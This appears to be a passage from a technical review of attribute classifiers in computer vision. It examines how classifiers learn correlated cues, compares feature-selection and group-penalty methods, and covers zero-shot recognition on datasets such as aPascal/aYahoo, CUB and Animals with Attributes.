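Another of their results suggests why recognizing categories from written descriptions is a more demanding test of attribute classifiers than learning them from photographs. They trained attribute classifiers on aPascal and used the predictions as inputs to an SVM that learned the aYahoo categories from photographs. Its accuracy was 69.8%, close to the 72.7% of an SVM that used the original features. A "wheel" score that really measures metal is still useful to the first SVM, which learns from the photographs that carriages have low "wheel" scores. A written description says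 that carriages have wheels, so the same score counts against the right answer. Much of the gap between 69.8% and the 32.5% from written descriptions comes from having photographs to learn from, but only the descriptions require the scores to measure the attributes they are named after.

The other two tasks use objects whose category has known typical attributes. If a reliable classifier indicates that one of these attributes is missing, such as a sail on a boat, the system reports its absence. Farhadi and colleagues checked 752 of these reports by hand and found 68.2% correct. The system also reports when a classifier detects an attribute the category does not normally have, such as skin on a dining table. They checked 951 such reports and found 47.3% correct.

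The accuracy of the reports of unexpected attributes nearly doubled, the largest gain of the three, but more than half of them were still wrong. The percentages cover only the reports the system made, so they don't show how many missing or unexpected attributes it overlooked.

One of the unexpected attributes was "leaf" in a picture of a bird, which Farhadi and colleagues count as a useful clue that the bird is in a tree. The classifier detected a real leaf inside the box around the bird. This is a success for a system that describes what is in the box, but "leaf" is not a property of the bird.

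Together, the results on these tasks resolve the main doubt about the correlation test, which is that selection might have lowered the correlation only by making the classifiers noisier. Noisier classifiers would have made written descriptions harder to use and the reports less accurate, but all three results went up.

### Where in the image the score comes from

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, so if each feature comes from a known place in the image, adding up the contributions by place shows which parts of the object produced the score. Jayaraman and colleagues describe one way to do this for birds, which is to multiply each feature value by its weight, take the absolute value and add up the results for each body part. If the features from a car's wheel area contribute 0.3 to a "wheel" score and those from its doors contribute 0.9, three quarters of the score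 comes from the doors, which suggests that the classifier has learned something about car bodies.

Farhadi and colleagues used a simpler version, marking the points in the image whose features had a high positive response. In their example pictures, classifiers trained on all features tend to respond to things that accompany the attribute. They warn that a "hair" classifier can end up detecting skin, which is plausible because pictures of hair usually show a face as well. With selected features, the marked points in some pictures fall roughly on the right place, such as an animal's snout or a row of windows. The marked points can also sometimes show what caused an unexpected report, such as skin in a picture of a motorbike.

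This test is useful because the classifiers were trained without location labels. A classifier can hardly place its evidence on the wheels of many different vehicles unless it has learned something specific to wheels. However, the 2009 evidence is limited to example pictures, with no count of how often the points fell in the right place. Location also cannot separate properties that share pixels, such as a bear's fur and its colour.

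Farhadi and colleagues thought that object detectors in general needed such tests. Pedestrian detectors worked well on pedestrian datasets such as INRIA, but nobody had a person detector trained on INRIA that also worked well on the more varied PASCAL images. They suspected that detectors were learning as much about the biases of their datasets as about the objects. They recommended testing a model on tasks it was not trained for but could do if it had learned the right concept, such as locating the attribute or working on new kinds of object.

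### What the selection step needs

The method compares objects within a category, so it cannot run on Animals with Attributes, which has only class-level labels. Even with instance-level labels, it works only for attributes that vary within a category. If every bird in the training set has visible feathers and nothing else does, no category contains both positive and negative examples of "feather" for the method to compare.

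Jayaraman and colleagues also point out that each comparison uses only one category's images, so features can correlate with the attribute by chance. In aPascal, most categories have between 150 and 1,000 objects, and according to the dataset page by Farhadi and colleagues, the training and test sets follow the training and validation sets of PASCAL VOC 2008. If that split is roughly even, the smallest of these categories have about 75 training objects. With 75 objects, about 80 of 9,751 unrelated features would be expected to have a correlation of 0.3 or more with the attribute, positive or negative. With 500 objects, hardly any would. A stronger L1 penalty would exclude more of these chance features, but it would also exclude real ones with weak effects.

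Jayaraman and colleagues also note that the method fails when two attributes vary together inside a category. For example, a dog facing the camera shows both its eyes and its snout, while a dog facing away shows neither. Comparing dogs with dogs would then select snout features for "eye" and eye features for "snout". Pooling dogs with cats, horses and sheep would not help, because the same parts vary together in those categories. By contrast, the method does exclude metal features for "wheel", because cars are metallic whether or not their wheels are visible.

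These limits may partly explain why Jayaraman and colleagues found only small gains over standard training when they re-tested the method in 2014.

### Training on the parts themselves

In *Attribute-Centric Recognition for Cross-category Generalization* (2010), Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem approached the same problem by training a wheel detector on boxes drawn around wheels, rather than having an algorithm work out which features belong to a wheel. They built the CORE dataset for this, with 2,800 images of 28 kinds of animal and vehicle, in which workers marked the parts of each object. Nineteen categories were available for training, and the other nine appeared only in testing.

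A box around a wheel contains much less of the car's body than a box around the whole car. The detectors also used histograms of brightness gradients, which describe shape and discard most colour information. Both choices make it harder to learn "metallic" in place of "wheel", but they don't eliminate the problem, since a tight box can still include the arch of the body above the wheel.

In 2009 the researchers aimed to remove correlations from the attribute predictions. In 2010 they kept the part detectors separate but added a probabilistic model that learned which parts, poses and functions go together, and used these correlations to infer attributes that the detectors could not pick up. The model distinguishes having legs from having visible legs, so it can still label a dog "has leg" when its legs are hidden. It can also infer that an animal can bite.

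Farhadi and colleagues' baseline detected familiar categories, such as "dog", and derived the attributes from those, much as Indirect Attribute Prediction does. The new system was better at detecting which parts an object has. Its average AUC was 0.747 for unfamiliar animals, compared with 0.648 for the baseline, and 0.752 for unfamiliar vehicles, compared with 0.723. It reached 0.929 for familiar vehicles, so a considerable gap between familiar and unfamiliar categories remained. The new system was worse than the baseline at placing unfamiliar animals in broad groups such as "four-legged animal", with an AUC of 0.591 compared with 0.618. They did not compare the 2010 system with their earlier feature selection, so these results do not show which is the better remedy.

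## Does making unrelated attributes use different image features help?

Comparing cars with other cars works only if some of the cars have hidden wheels, and many attributes hardly vary within a category. In 2014, Jayaraman and colleagues proposed a method that does not need this variation, so it also works on Animals with Attributes (AwA). They train all the attribute classifiers together and add information about what the attribute words mean. Classifiers for related attributes, such as "brown" and "yellow", should rely on the same image features, while those for unrelated attributes, such as "brown" and "furry", should rely on different ones. If "brown" uses colour features and "furry" uses texture features, both classifiers can be right about a white rabbit, even if every furry animal in the training set was brown.

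Jayaraman and colleagues use "feature sharing" to mean that related attributes use the same image features, and "feature competition" to mean that unrelated attributes use different ones. Their method detected attributes in unseen categories better than the alternatives on all three datasets they tried. However, the formula they minimize includes only feature sharing, so competition cannot have produced the gains.

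### Feature lists and attribute groups

A learning algorithm can reserve colour features for "brown" only if some image features record colour alone. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore separate features by type and by location in the image. For aPascal/aYahoo, they start from the 9,751 features of Farhadi and colleagues, which are already separated this way. For the bird dataset CUB, they centre a window on each of 15 annotated body parts. According to their supplement, each window is a third of the width and height of the bird's bounding box and gives 900 features, or 13,500 per bird.

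They then shorten each histogram separately with principal component analysis, which replaces many numbers with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation. Each remaining number therefore still describes one type of measurement in one place, such as the colour around the belly.

The other input is a division of the attributes into groups of related meaning.

| Dataset | Seen categories | Unseen categories | Attributes | Groups | Features per image |
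|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 100 | 100 | 312 | 28 | 375 |
| AwA | 40 | 10 | 85 | 9 | 290 |
| aPY-25 | 20 | 12 | 25 | 3 | 105 |

CUB comes with its attributes already grouped. One group is belly colour, with 15 colours from blue to buff, and another is beak shape, which includes "hooked", "curved" and "dagger". The AwA groups, such as colour, texture and shape, follow a suggestion by Lampert. For aPascal/aYahoo, Jayaraman and colleagues sorted 25 of the 64 attributes into shapes, materials and facial parts, and call this version aPY-25. Every attribute belongs to exactly one group.

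The groups have to suit the features. Grouping attributes by body part would achieve nothing if the features recorded no locations.

### Three penalties

The weights of all the classifiers form a table with one row per feature and one column per attribute, where $w_{dm}$ is the weight on feature $d$ in the classifier for attribute $m$. Jayaraman and colleagues compare three training methods that minimize the standard logistic regression error, summed over all attributes, plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on this table.

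The lasso penalty adds up the absolute values of all the weights, $\sum_d \sum_m |w_{dm}|$. It is the L1 penalty from within-category selection, applied to every attribute at once. The "all-sharing" penalty takes the weights that all attributes give to one feature, computes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), and adds up the results over features. The proposed penalty computes that square root separately for each group $S_l$:

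$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\sum_{m \in S_l} w_{dm}^2}$$

The penalty is the same as the all-sharing penalty if all the attributes form a single group, and the same as the lasso if each attribute has its own group.

Suppose one attribute needs a weight of 3 and another needs a weight of 4. The weights can be on the same feature or on two different features. The table lists the penalties for each arrangement, including the exclusive lasso from an earlier paper.

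| Penalty | Both weights on one feature | Weights on two features |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 7 | 7 |
| All-sharing | 5 | 7 |
| Proposed, attributes in the same group | 5 | 7 |
| Proposed, attributes in different groups | 7 | 7 |
| Exclusive lasso | 49 | 25 |

The penalty is smaller when attributes in a group share a feature. Weights of 3 and 4 add $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ to the penalty if they are on the same feature, and 7 if they are on different ones. The reduction is proportionally largest for small weights. If "brown belly" already has a weight of 4 on a feature, giving "yellow belly" a weight of 0.1 there adds about 0.001 to the penalty, compared with 0.1 on a feature that no belly colour uses yet. Attributes in a group therefore tend to select the same features.

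### The formula contains no competition

Jayaraman and colleagues write that even if "brown" and "furry" always occur together in training, there is "pressure to select distinct features in their classifiers". But the two attributes are in different groups, and in the table the penalty for such attributes is 7 whether or not they share a feature.

The same is true of the whole training problem. The training error is a sum over attributes and the penalty is a sum over groups, so one can sort all the terms by group:

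$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\sum_{m \in S_l}\text{error}_m + \lambda \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sqrt{\sum_{m \in S_l} w_{dm}^2}\right]$$

Each bracket contains only the weights of one group, so minimizing the total is the same as minimizing each bracket separately. For a given $\lambda$, training the colour classifiers separately from the texture classifiers therefore gives the same result as training them together, and the weights learned for "brown" have no effect on those learned for "furry".

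Jayaraman and colleagues start their argument for competition from the lasso. Its penalty treats the table's rows and columns alike, so it favours zeros in both, and they take zeros in a row to mean that attributes compete for that feature. But the lasso penalizes each weight separately, so the penalty for "furry" using a colour feature is the same whether or not "brown" already uses it.

The supplement does contain one step that links the groups. Jayaraman and colleagues square the entire penalty, after adding up all features and groups, to make the problem easier to solve. A larger weight anywhere then increases the penalty on every other weight, by the same factor for every feature. This is equivalent to changing $\lambda$, and they note that squaring "preserves the same path of solutions". With weights of 3 and 4 in different groups, the squared total is 49 whether or not the two attributes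 share a feature. Chen and colleagues restate the original formula in their 2017 chapter and refer to the 2014 paper for the optimization. The groups are therefore linked only by the common $\lambda$, which Jayaraman and colleagues choose once for all attributes.

A penalty with real competition already existed. Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010), in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*, designed one for variables that compete with each other. Applied to attributes, it adds up the absolute weights on each feature and squares that sum before moving on to the next feature:

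$$\sum_{d}\left(\sum_{m}|w_{dm}|\right)^2$$

Under the exclusive lasso, two attributes with weights 3 and 4 on the same feature incur a penalty of $(3+4)^2 = 49$, compared with $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$ on separate features. If "brown" already has a weight of 3 on a feature, giving "furry" a small weight there adds about six times that weight to the penalty, while the same weight on an unused feature adds almost nothing. Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues (2014), in *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via $\ell_{1,2}$-norm*, contrast the ordinary group lasso, which selects some groups and drops others, with the exclusive version, which selects some members within each group. Jayaraman and colleagues use a penalty of the ordinary kind. They cite the exclusive lasso but argue that methods of this type exploit the mutual exclusivity of object labels, which attributes do not share.

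### How groups can still separate "brown" from "furry"

The proposed method can still separate the two attributes, because each is grouped with different attributes. Suppose "brown" and "furry" have identical training labels, and a classifier for either could use a colour feature or a texture feature equally well, with a weight of 4. The colour group also contains "grey", which already has a weight of 3 on the colour feature. If "brown" uses that feature too, the group's penalty rises from 3 to 5, whereas using the texture feature, which no colour attribute uses, would add 4. The penalty therefore favours the colour feature for "brown". Likewise, if "scaly" already uses the texture feature in the texture group, the penalty favours that feature for "furry".

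The method puts "brown" and "furry" on different features, although no term in the formula compares them. The extra information comes from "grey" and "scaly", whose labels in this example do not match those of "furry" and "brown". In effect, the method pools the labels of related attributes to decide which features matter for all of them. Jayaraman and colleagues also describe this benefit, which is the part of their account that the formula supports.

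Competition alone could not have done this, because a rule that only keeps attributes apart doesn't specify which feature belongs to which word. Under the exclusive lasso, the penalty is $4^2+4^2=32$ when "brown" uses colour and "furry" uses texture. It is also 32 if the assignment is reversed or if each attribute's weight is split evenly between the two features.

The pooling can fail if all the attributes in a group share the same misleading cue. If grey animals in the training set were also recognizable by their texture, learning "grey" could push the "brown" classifier towards texture too. An attribute alone in its group would have only its own labels to guide its choice of features. The method also encourages attributes in one group to use the same features, which is a problem if they need to be told apart. In aPY-25, for example, "eye", "ear" and "mouth" are grouped as facial parts.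 Jayaraman and colleagues criticized within-category selection because it cannot separate two attributes that always vary together within a category. If "eye" and "ear" do so, grouping them as facial parts does not separate them either.

### The comparison on 422 attributes

The three datasets have 422 attributes in total. Jayaraman and colleagues trained every method on 60% of the images of the seen categories, with the same features. The "standard" method trains a separate logistic regression classifier for each attribute, with a penalty on squared weights. The "within-category" method uses the selection step of Farhadi and colleagues, then logistic regression as the final classifier. For CUB, Jayaraman and colleagues kept only birds with the most common pattern of visible parts, which is every part except the left leg and left eye.

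There are three test sets. "Unseen" contains images of the unseen categories, and "all-seen" contains new images of the seen ones. "Hard-seen" contains the all-seen images whose attribute value differs from the typical value for their category.

The figures are average precision, averaged over all attributes in a dataset. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the share of images with a given attribute differs between test sets.

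| Dataset and test set | Standard | Within-category | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, unseen | 0.1836 | 0.1909 | 0.2114 |
| CUB, hard-seen | 0.2706 | 0.2756 | 0.2962 |
| CUB, all-seen | 0.2369 | 0.2406 | 0.2654 |
| AwA, unseen | 0.5366 | – | 0.5497 |
| AwA, all-seen | 0.6687 | – | 0.6480 |
| aPY-25, unseen | 0.2727 | 0.2729 | 0.2989 |
| aPY-25, hard-seen | 0.2845 | 0.2776 | 0.3318 |
| aPY-25, all-seen | 0.3772 | 0.3595 | 0.3021 |

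AwA has no within-category result and no hard-seen set because it labels only whole categories.

The proposed method performs best on every unseen and hard-seen set. On unseen categories, its gain over standard training is 15% for CUB, 10% for aPY-25 and 2% for AwA. Jayaraman and colleagues also plot each attribute's score and find that the method does better on nearly all 422, so the average gains don't come from just a few attributes.

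Within-category selection helped much less. Its score on unseen aPY-25 categories barely changed, from 0.2727 to 0.2729, and on hard-seen aPY-25 images it was slightly worse than standard training. In the 2009 study, selection had improved several attributes on the same datasets, so the benefit may depend on which attributes the test includes and on the final classifier.

### Do the gains come from learning the right property?

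On familiar categories, the proposed method did 3% worse than standard training on AwA and 20% worse on aPY-25. Jayaraman and colleagues treat this as evidence that it learned the right property. A classifier that stops using a correlated cue should do worse where the correlation still holds and better where it has changed, as this method did.

A classifier can also lose accuracy on familiar categories simply because a penalty restricts it too much. On aPY-25, the lasso and all-sharing methods both scored lower than standard training on the all-seen set (0.3184 and 0.2560), but they did no better than standard training on unseen categories (0.2713 and 0.2601). A restrictive penalty was therefore not enough to produce the gain on unseen categories, so the groups must have contributed.

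The lasso and all-sharing methods scored 0.2925 and 0.2934 on the hard-seen set of aPY-25, compared with 0.2845 for standard training. On hard-seen images, predicting the attribute from the category ranks every image without the attribute above every image with it. A method can therefore improve by becoming worse at recognizing categories, without becoming better at detecting the attribute, which makes a gain on this set alone weaker evidence. The proposed method's results are more convincing because it improved on both hard-seen images and unseen categories.

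CUB does not show the trade-off. The proposed method improved by 12% on familiar birds, where the old correlations still hold, and by only slightly more on unseen birds. Correlations also change little in this dataset. In *Addressing Target Shift in Zero-shot Learning using Grouped Adversarial Learning*, Chemmengath, Paul and colleagues (2020) measured how much the correlation between each pair of attributes weakens or reverses from seen to unseen categories, counting pairs whose correlation strengthens as zero. For example, the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" falls from 0.71 in aPascal to 0.17 in aYahoo, which would count as 0.54. The average over all pairs was 0.161 for AwA2, 0.073 for aPascal/aYahoo and 0.019 for CUB.

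The study divided the birds differently, into 150 seen and 50 unseen species, but a random division into 100 and 100 is unlikely to change correlations much more. Most of the gain on CUB therefore probably came from pooling labels within groups, which gives the method more examples for deciding which parts of the bird matter. The gain is real, but it is weak evidence that standard classifiers used the wrong cues and the new ones did not.

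Jayaraman and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for every method on held-out images from unseen categories, so they selected the settings that work best after the correlations have changed. All the methods had this advantage, but someone training a classifier for categories that nobody has photographed yet would not have it.

In their supplement, Jayaraman and colleagues report that, for the proposed method on CUB, performance on hard-seen images predicts performance on unseen species much better than performance on all-seen images does. Choosing $\lambda$ on 200 hard-seen images gave an average precision of about 0.224 on unseen species, compared with 0.215 when they chose it on all-seen images. For the other methods, the $\lambda$ that suited hard-seen images was often a poor choice for unseen categories. They argue that a classifier that no longer depends on the training correlations should have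 one best setting for any new mix of attributes, while a classifier that does depend on them needs tuning to each mix. They report this result for all three datasets, but AwA has no hard-seen set by their own definition, so the AwA part is difficult to interpret.

### Recognizing and grouping unseen categories

Jayaraman and colleagues also measured zero-shot accuracy by putting the outputs of each method into Direct Attribute Prediction.

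| Dataset | Unseen categories | Standard | Within-category | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 100 | 9.67% | 9.15% | 10.70% |
| AwA | 10 | 26.29% | – | 30.64% |
| aPY-25 | 12 | 20.09% | 20.00% | 19.43% |

The gain on AwA is larger than the small rise in average precision suggests. A plausible reason is that Direct Attribute Prediction treats the attributes as independent, so it counts the same mistake several times when several classifiers rely on the same cue. Classifiers that rely on different features can make mistakes that are less correlated.

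On aPY-25, the proposed method detected unseen attributes better but recognized slightly fewer objects. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that the recognition step is less reliable with only 25 attributes. That could explain why better classifiers didn't improve recognition, but not why the proposed method did worse than the standard method, which used the same 25 attributes.

They also clustered images of unseen categories by their predicted attributes and compared the clusters with the true categories using normalized mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for clusters unrelated to the categories. The proposed method raised it from 0.176 to 0.248 on aPY-25, from 0.224 to 0.241 on AwA and from 0.570 to 0.594 for bird species. Clustering does not use the names of the attributes, so a "furry" score that consistently measured brownness could still help to group brown bears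 together. The result is therefore evidence that the scores are more informative, but little evidence that they match their names.

### Which parts of the bird produce the score

On CUB, Jayaraman and colleagues also added up how much each body part contributes to a classifier's score. In their "brown wing" example, the standard classifier relies mainly on the bird's head, while the proposed one relies almost entirely on the wing. Their other examples are "blue back", "olive back", "crested head" and "spatulate beak", and overall the proposed method relies on the right part more often.

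This is the most direct evidence that the method changed what the classifiers detect. It also fits the pooled-label explanation. The wing colours form one group, and across many species the features that distinguish brown wings from blue, black and white ones are measured at the wing. But the evidence consists of selected pictures, and the conditions were favourable. Annotators had marked every part by hand, including on the test images, so the method only had to select the wing features and didn't have to find the wing.

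Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, used the same penalty without marked parts. Their neural network learns one list of numbers per attribute, a "prototype", and compares it with the features at every location in the image. The highest match is the attribute's score, and its location shows where the network found the attribute. The penalty applies to the prototypes, which are grouped mostly by body part.

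They used this method to locate bird parts and counted a part as correct if the predicted box sufficiently overlapped the true one. Adding the penalty raised the share of correct parts from 35.2% to 49.0%. The share rose from 38.8% to 60.2% for heads but only from 25.2% to 25.9% for backs. Zero-shot accuracy rose much less, by 0.3 percentage points on CUB, 1.4 on AwA2 and 0.5 on SUN, a dataset of scenes. The follow-up paper, *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning* (2022), lists the same three gains.

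Xu and colleagues also describe the penalty as feature competition between groups. The groups affect one another in their network, unlike in the 2014 method, because all the attributes help train the same image features. But the penalty is still the same whether or not two groups share a feature. They report that the network still seems to confuse "white belly" with "white breast" in some images. These attributes describe different parts and often occur together, so competition between groups would need to separate pairs like this.

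### When removing the correlated cue makes things worse

Chemmengath and colleagues tested a training method that does set attributes against each other. One part of the model learns features for attribute A while another learns to predict attribute B from those features. Training also adjusts A's features to make that prediction fail. The strength of this pressure, also written $\lambda$, determines how much information about B remains in A's features.

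The first test used artificial data in which each example has ten numbers, five informative about A and five about B. The two labels had a correlation of 0.6 in training, and the test sets covered correlations from −1 to 1. The accuracy of ordinary logistic regression rose and fell with the correlation in the test set, as expected from a classifier for A that also uses B's features. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy depended much less on the correlation, and this setting was the most accurate when A and B were uncorrelated in the test set.

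With a larger $\lambda$, the classifier gave negative weights to B's features. Such a "furry" classifier would count brownness as evidence against fur, although no training example supported this. Negative weights are best if brown and furry tend not to occur together in the test set, but they are a new mistake if the two are unrelated. When the correlation is stronger in the test set than in training, any pressure to ignore it reduces accuracy.

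For real images, Chemmengath and colleagues therefore encourage the use of different features only between groups of attributes, and only where the correlation weakens or reverses in the unseen categories. They find these changes by using the unseen categories' attribute lists during training. Grouping attributes by these changes worked better than grouping them by meaning. On AwA2, the method improved four zero-shot systems by 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points. On a new split of the animals that makes correlations change as much as possible, it improved them by 5.1 to 17.2 points.

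The gains were larger where the correlations changed more, which supports the idea that changed correlations cause some of the errors. But the same systems also improved on CUB by 2.1 to 7.6 points, even though correlations there barely change, so some of the benefit must have another source, as with the 2014 results on birds. The method also requires a list of the categories the classifier will be used on, so it doesn't produce a "furry" classifier that one could use on any new kind of object.

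Giving up context can cause errors on images where the attribute itself is hard to see. Jayaraman and colleagues found that their 2014 method misclassified some images that standard training gets right, for attributes such as "feather", "furry", "vegetation" and "black breast". These images are often blurred or show very small objects. In a low-resolution picture of a bird, for instance, their classifier missed the feathers, and they suggest that recognizing other parts of the bird might have helped.

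## When should a classifier use the category or co-occurring attributes?

Anyone who recognizes a blurred bird by its outline knows that it has feathers, but a classifier that relies only on feather texture can't infer this. Some researchers therefore built models that deliberately use correlations between attributes. When an image holds little evidence for one attribute, these models rely on the attributes that usually accompany it, so "has ear" counts as evidence for "has eye". Chen and colleagues call this approach essentially the opposite of their own goal.

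### Predicting the category and its attributes together

*A Discriminative Latent Model of Object Classes and Attributes* (Wang and Mori, 2010) gives the example of a bird whose eye covers a tiny part of the picture. People will say the bird has an eye, probably because they recognize a bird, or at least an animal, not because they have found the eye. Knowing the category matters even more for attributes such as "edible", which have no typical appearance. A mailbox and a trash can may both be blue, metal and boxy, and a viewer has to identify them to know what each is for.

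Their model scores every combination of a category $y$ and a full list of attribute values $h$ for an image $x$:

$$C_y(x)+\sum_j G_j(x,h_j)+\sum_j S_{y,j}(x,h_j)+\sum_{(j,k)}P_{jk}(h_j,h_k)+\sum_j V_{y,j}(h_j)$$

For each category, the model finds the attribute list with the highest total, and it then picks the category whose total is highest.

| Term | What it contributes when the category is "bird" |
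|---|---|
| $C_y$ | Score for "bird" from a category classifier that ignores attributes |
| $G_j$ | Score for "eye" from a classifier trained on all categories |
| $S_{y,j}$ | Score for "eye" from a classifier trained only on birds |
| $P_{jk}$ | Weight for a pair of attribute values, such as "head" with "eye" |
| $V_{y,j}$ | Weight for how usual "eye" is among birds |

Wang and Mori's model uses only 63 of the 2,016 possible pairs of aPascal attributes. They measure how much knowing one attribute helps predict another in the training data, then keep the strongest links that connect all the attributes without forming a loop. Having no loops makes the best list of attributes quick to compute.

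Suppose the model is scoring the category "bird" for a picture in which the eye is hard to see. The two "eye" classifiers together favour "no eye" by 0.4, but the link with "head" favours "eye" by 0.3, and the usual value for birds favours it by 0.5. The total favours "eye" by 0.4, which is correct. If the bird were facing away from the camera, the total would still favour "eye" unless the classifiers favoured "no eye" by more than 0.8. That answer would be wrong by aPascal's labels, which record the parts that are visible, even though the bird has eyes.

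The classifiers trained on a single category allow for an attribute looking different on different objects, since a cat's legs are furry and a person's are usually covered in cloth. They also keep out some correlated cues, as comparing cars only with cars does. The model therefore combines classifiers that reduce the learning of correlated context with terms that deliberately use correlations.

Farhadi and colleagues had found that attributes hardly helped a model name objects. Wang and Mori tested their joint model on this task against an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) that used the same 9,751 image features. The joint model raised accuracy, averaged over categories, from 38.5% to 46.3% on aPascal and from 66.0% to 71.5% on aYahoo.

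Every category in these tests also appeared in the training images. For aYahoo, Wang and Mori randomly split the images of the twelve categories, training on one half and testing on the other. The correlations between attributes and categories were therefore the same in training and testing, which is the best case for using them. The tests did not measure how a classifier trained on cars would perform on a wooden carriage.

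Wang and Mori's results also do not show that the predicted attributes were correct. During training, their model chooses the attribute values that give the highest total score and is penalized only for wrong categories, so a wrong attribute value that helps identify the object is not penalized. The true attribute labels still affect the model through the attribute classifiers. Wang and Mori also tried fixing the attributes of the training images at their true values, but this worked less well, they believe because the true values are not available at test time.

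Hwang, Sha and Grauman (2011), in *Sharing Features Between Objects and Their Attributes*, instead linked category recognition and attribute detection through shared image features. Their method favours features useful for both tasks, and alternates between learning these features and learning each classifier's weights on them. On datasets of animals and outdoor scenes, it significantly outperformed ordinary category classifiers and direct attribute prediction. If "zebra" and "striped" need the same features, each task provides extra evidence about which features matter. But a feature that identifies bears helps with both "bear" and "furry", so sharing can strengthen a cue that fails on a white rabbit.

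Correlations can still help with unseen categories if they hold across a whole domain, like those in Farhadi and colleagues' 2010 system. Having a mouth and being able to bite go together in most animals, whichever ones are in the training set.

### A separate classifier for each category

Wang and Mori's model has one "leg" classifier for cats and another for people, but it can learn each one only from labelled pictures of that category. Most combinations of category and attribute have too few pictures. Chen and Grauman's "analogous attributes" method, introduced in 2014, addresses this by inferring a missing classifier, such as "striped" for dogs, from existing ones.

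The obvious way to get a "fluffy" classifier for dogs is to train it on dogs alone. In Chen and colleagues' initial experiments, this did worse than one "fluffy" classifier for all categories. Some combinations had too few examples, and training on dogs alone ignores what fluffy dogs have in common with other fluffy things. Chen and colleagues therefore train on every category but penalize errors on dogs more heavily. The SVM minimizes

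$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C_s\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{dogs}}\xi_i + C_o\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{others}}\gamma_j, \qquad C_o < C_s,$$

where $\xi_i$ and $\gamma_j$ measure how badly the classifier gets each image wrong.

This still requires some dogs with the attribute and some without it. In one dataset, a part of ImageNet with 384 categories and 25 attributes, such examples exist for 1,498 of the 9,600 category-attribute pairs (16%). In SUN, which has 280 kinds of scene and 59 attributes, they exist for 37%.

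To infer the rest, Chen and colleagues arrange all the weights in a three-dimensional table, or tensor, indexed by category $t$, attribute $m$ and image feature $d$. They assume that a small set of hidden factors explains the whole table:

$$w_{tmd}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}O_{kt}\,A_{km}\,C_{kd}$$

The method gives each category, attribute and feature its own list of $K$ numbers. It estimates these lists from the known weights, then multiplies them to fill in the missing weights.

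With a single factor, this means using ratios. Suppose a texture feature has a weight of 1 in "spotted" for cats, 2 in "striped" for cats and 3 in "spotted" for dogs. For cats, the weight in "striped" is twice the weight in "spotted", so the inferred weight in "striped" for dogs is 3 × 2 = 6. With many factors, an inferred classifier can combine several sources. Chen and colleagues suggest that stripes on a dog might look like stripes on a zebra, with shading that depends on the body shape dogs share with cats. They estimate the factors many times by random sampling and average the resulting weights.

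For the test, they removed one trained classifier at a time, inferred a replacement from the others and compared the two. The figures are mean average precision.

| Classifier | ImageNet | SUN |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the category | 0.730 | 0.651 |
| Inferred | 0.726 | 0.643 |
| One for all categories | 0.714 | 0.634 |
| Borrowed from the most similar category | 0.619 | – |
| Chance | 0.518 | 0.541 |

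The inferred classifiers recovered about 72% of the gain from category-specific training on ImageNet and 53% on SUN, though that gain is only around one percentage point. They were at least as accurate as the general classifier for 79% of the combinations.

The test also may not fully support the claim that the inferred classifiers need no labelled images of the category. By their description, Chen and colleagues removed the "furry" classifier for dogs but not the dog photographs used to train it. The "furry" classifier for cats was also trained on dogs, with a lower penalty, so the inferred classifier may have benefited indirectly from those photographs.

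The method helped most where an attribute looks unusual on a particular object, like the spots on a killer whale. It could make results worse where the attribute looks much the same on every object, as with "black", or where more varied examples help, as with "symmetrical". In one picture, the general classifier called a Ferris wheel "smooth", probably because the background was smooth, while the inferred classifier for wheels picked a wheel that was actually smooth. Limiting the table to 42 kinds of dog raised the inferred classifiers' score on dogs from 0.717 to 0.736. Classifiers trained on each kind scored 0.748.

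A "fluffy" classifier that has to separate fluffy dogs from smooth ones gains little from detecting dogs, though it may still rely on colour if the fluffy dogs happen to be white. Using it requires knowing that the object is a dog, and the method can infer a "striped" classifier for dogs only if it already has other attribute classifiers for dogs. The method therefore extends to new combinations of known categories and known attributes, but it provides nothing specific for a new kind of object, where learning correlated context does the most damage.

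### Allowing for a classifier's known errors

Another option is to keep the faulty classifiers and make the zero-shot decision allow for their errors. Jayaraman and Grauman did this in *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014). Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP) uses each classifier's confidence about an image but ignores how often the classifier is wrong. Their method measures the errors and uses them as follows:

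1. Set aside a fifth of the attribute-labelled images and measure how often each classifier's score exceeds a given threshold, both when the attribute is present and when it is absent.
2. Build 100 decision trees for each unseen category from the written attribute lists. Each step in a tree asks whether the score for one attribute exceeds a threshold.
3. Divide every category between the two branches according to the measured rates. If the "gray" classifier responds to only 60% of gray things, 60% of "elephant" follows the "yes" branch and 40% follows the "no" branch.
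4. At each step, choose the question that best separates the target category from the others after this division.
5. Send a new image's actual scores down the trees and average the target category's share at the places where the image ends up.

For example, suppose a tree has to distinguish an elephant from a polar bear. With perfect classifiers, either "gray" or "tusks" would settle it and provide 1 bit of information. If the "gray" classifier responds to 60% of gray things and 20% of others, it provides only 0.12 bits. If the "tusks" classifier responds to 90% of animals with tusks and 20% of others, it provides 0.40 bits, so the tree uses "tusks". A classifier that responds equally often whether or not the attribute is present provides no information, so the tree never uses it.

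The method also allows for images that don't match their category's attribute list. A person has hands, but a photograph may not show them. Jayaraman and Grauman therefore add copies of each list in which they change 15% of the "yes" entries to "no" for Animals with Attributes (AwA) and 30% for aPascal/aYahoo. They change none for SUN, where attributes such as "climbing" for a mountain rarely depend on how someone took the picture.

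The table shows the share of images from unseen categories that each method named correctly.

| Method | AwA | aPascal/aYahoo | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 40.5% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Trees that ignore errors | 36.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Trees that allow for errors | 43.0% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
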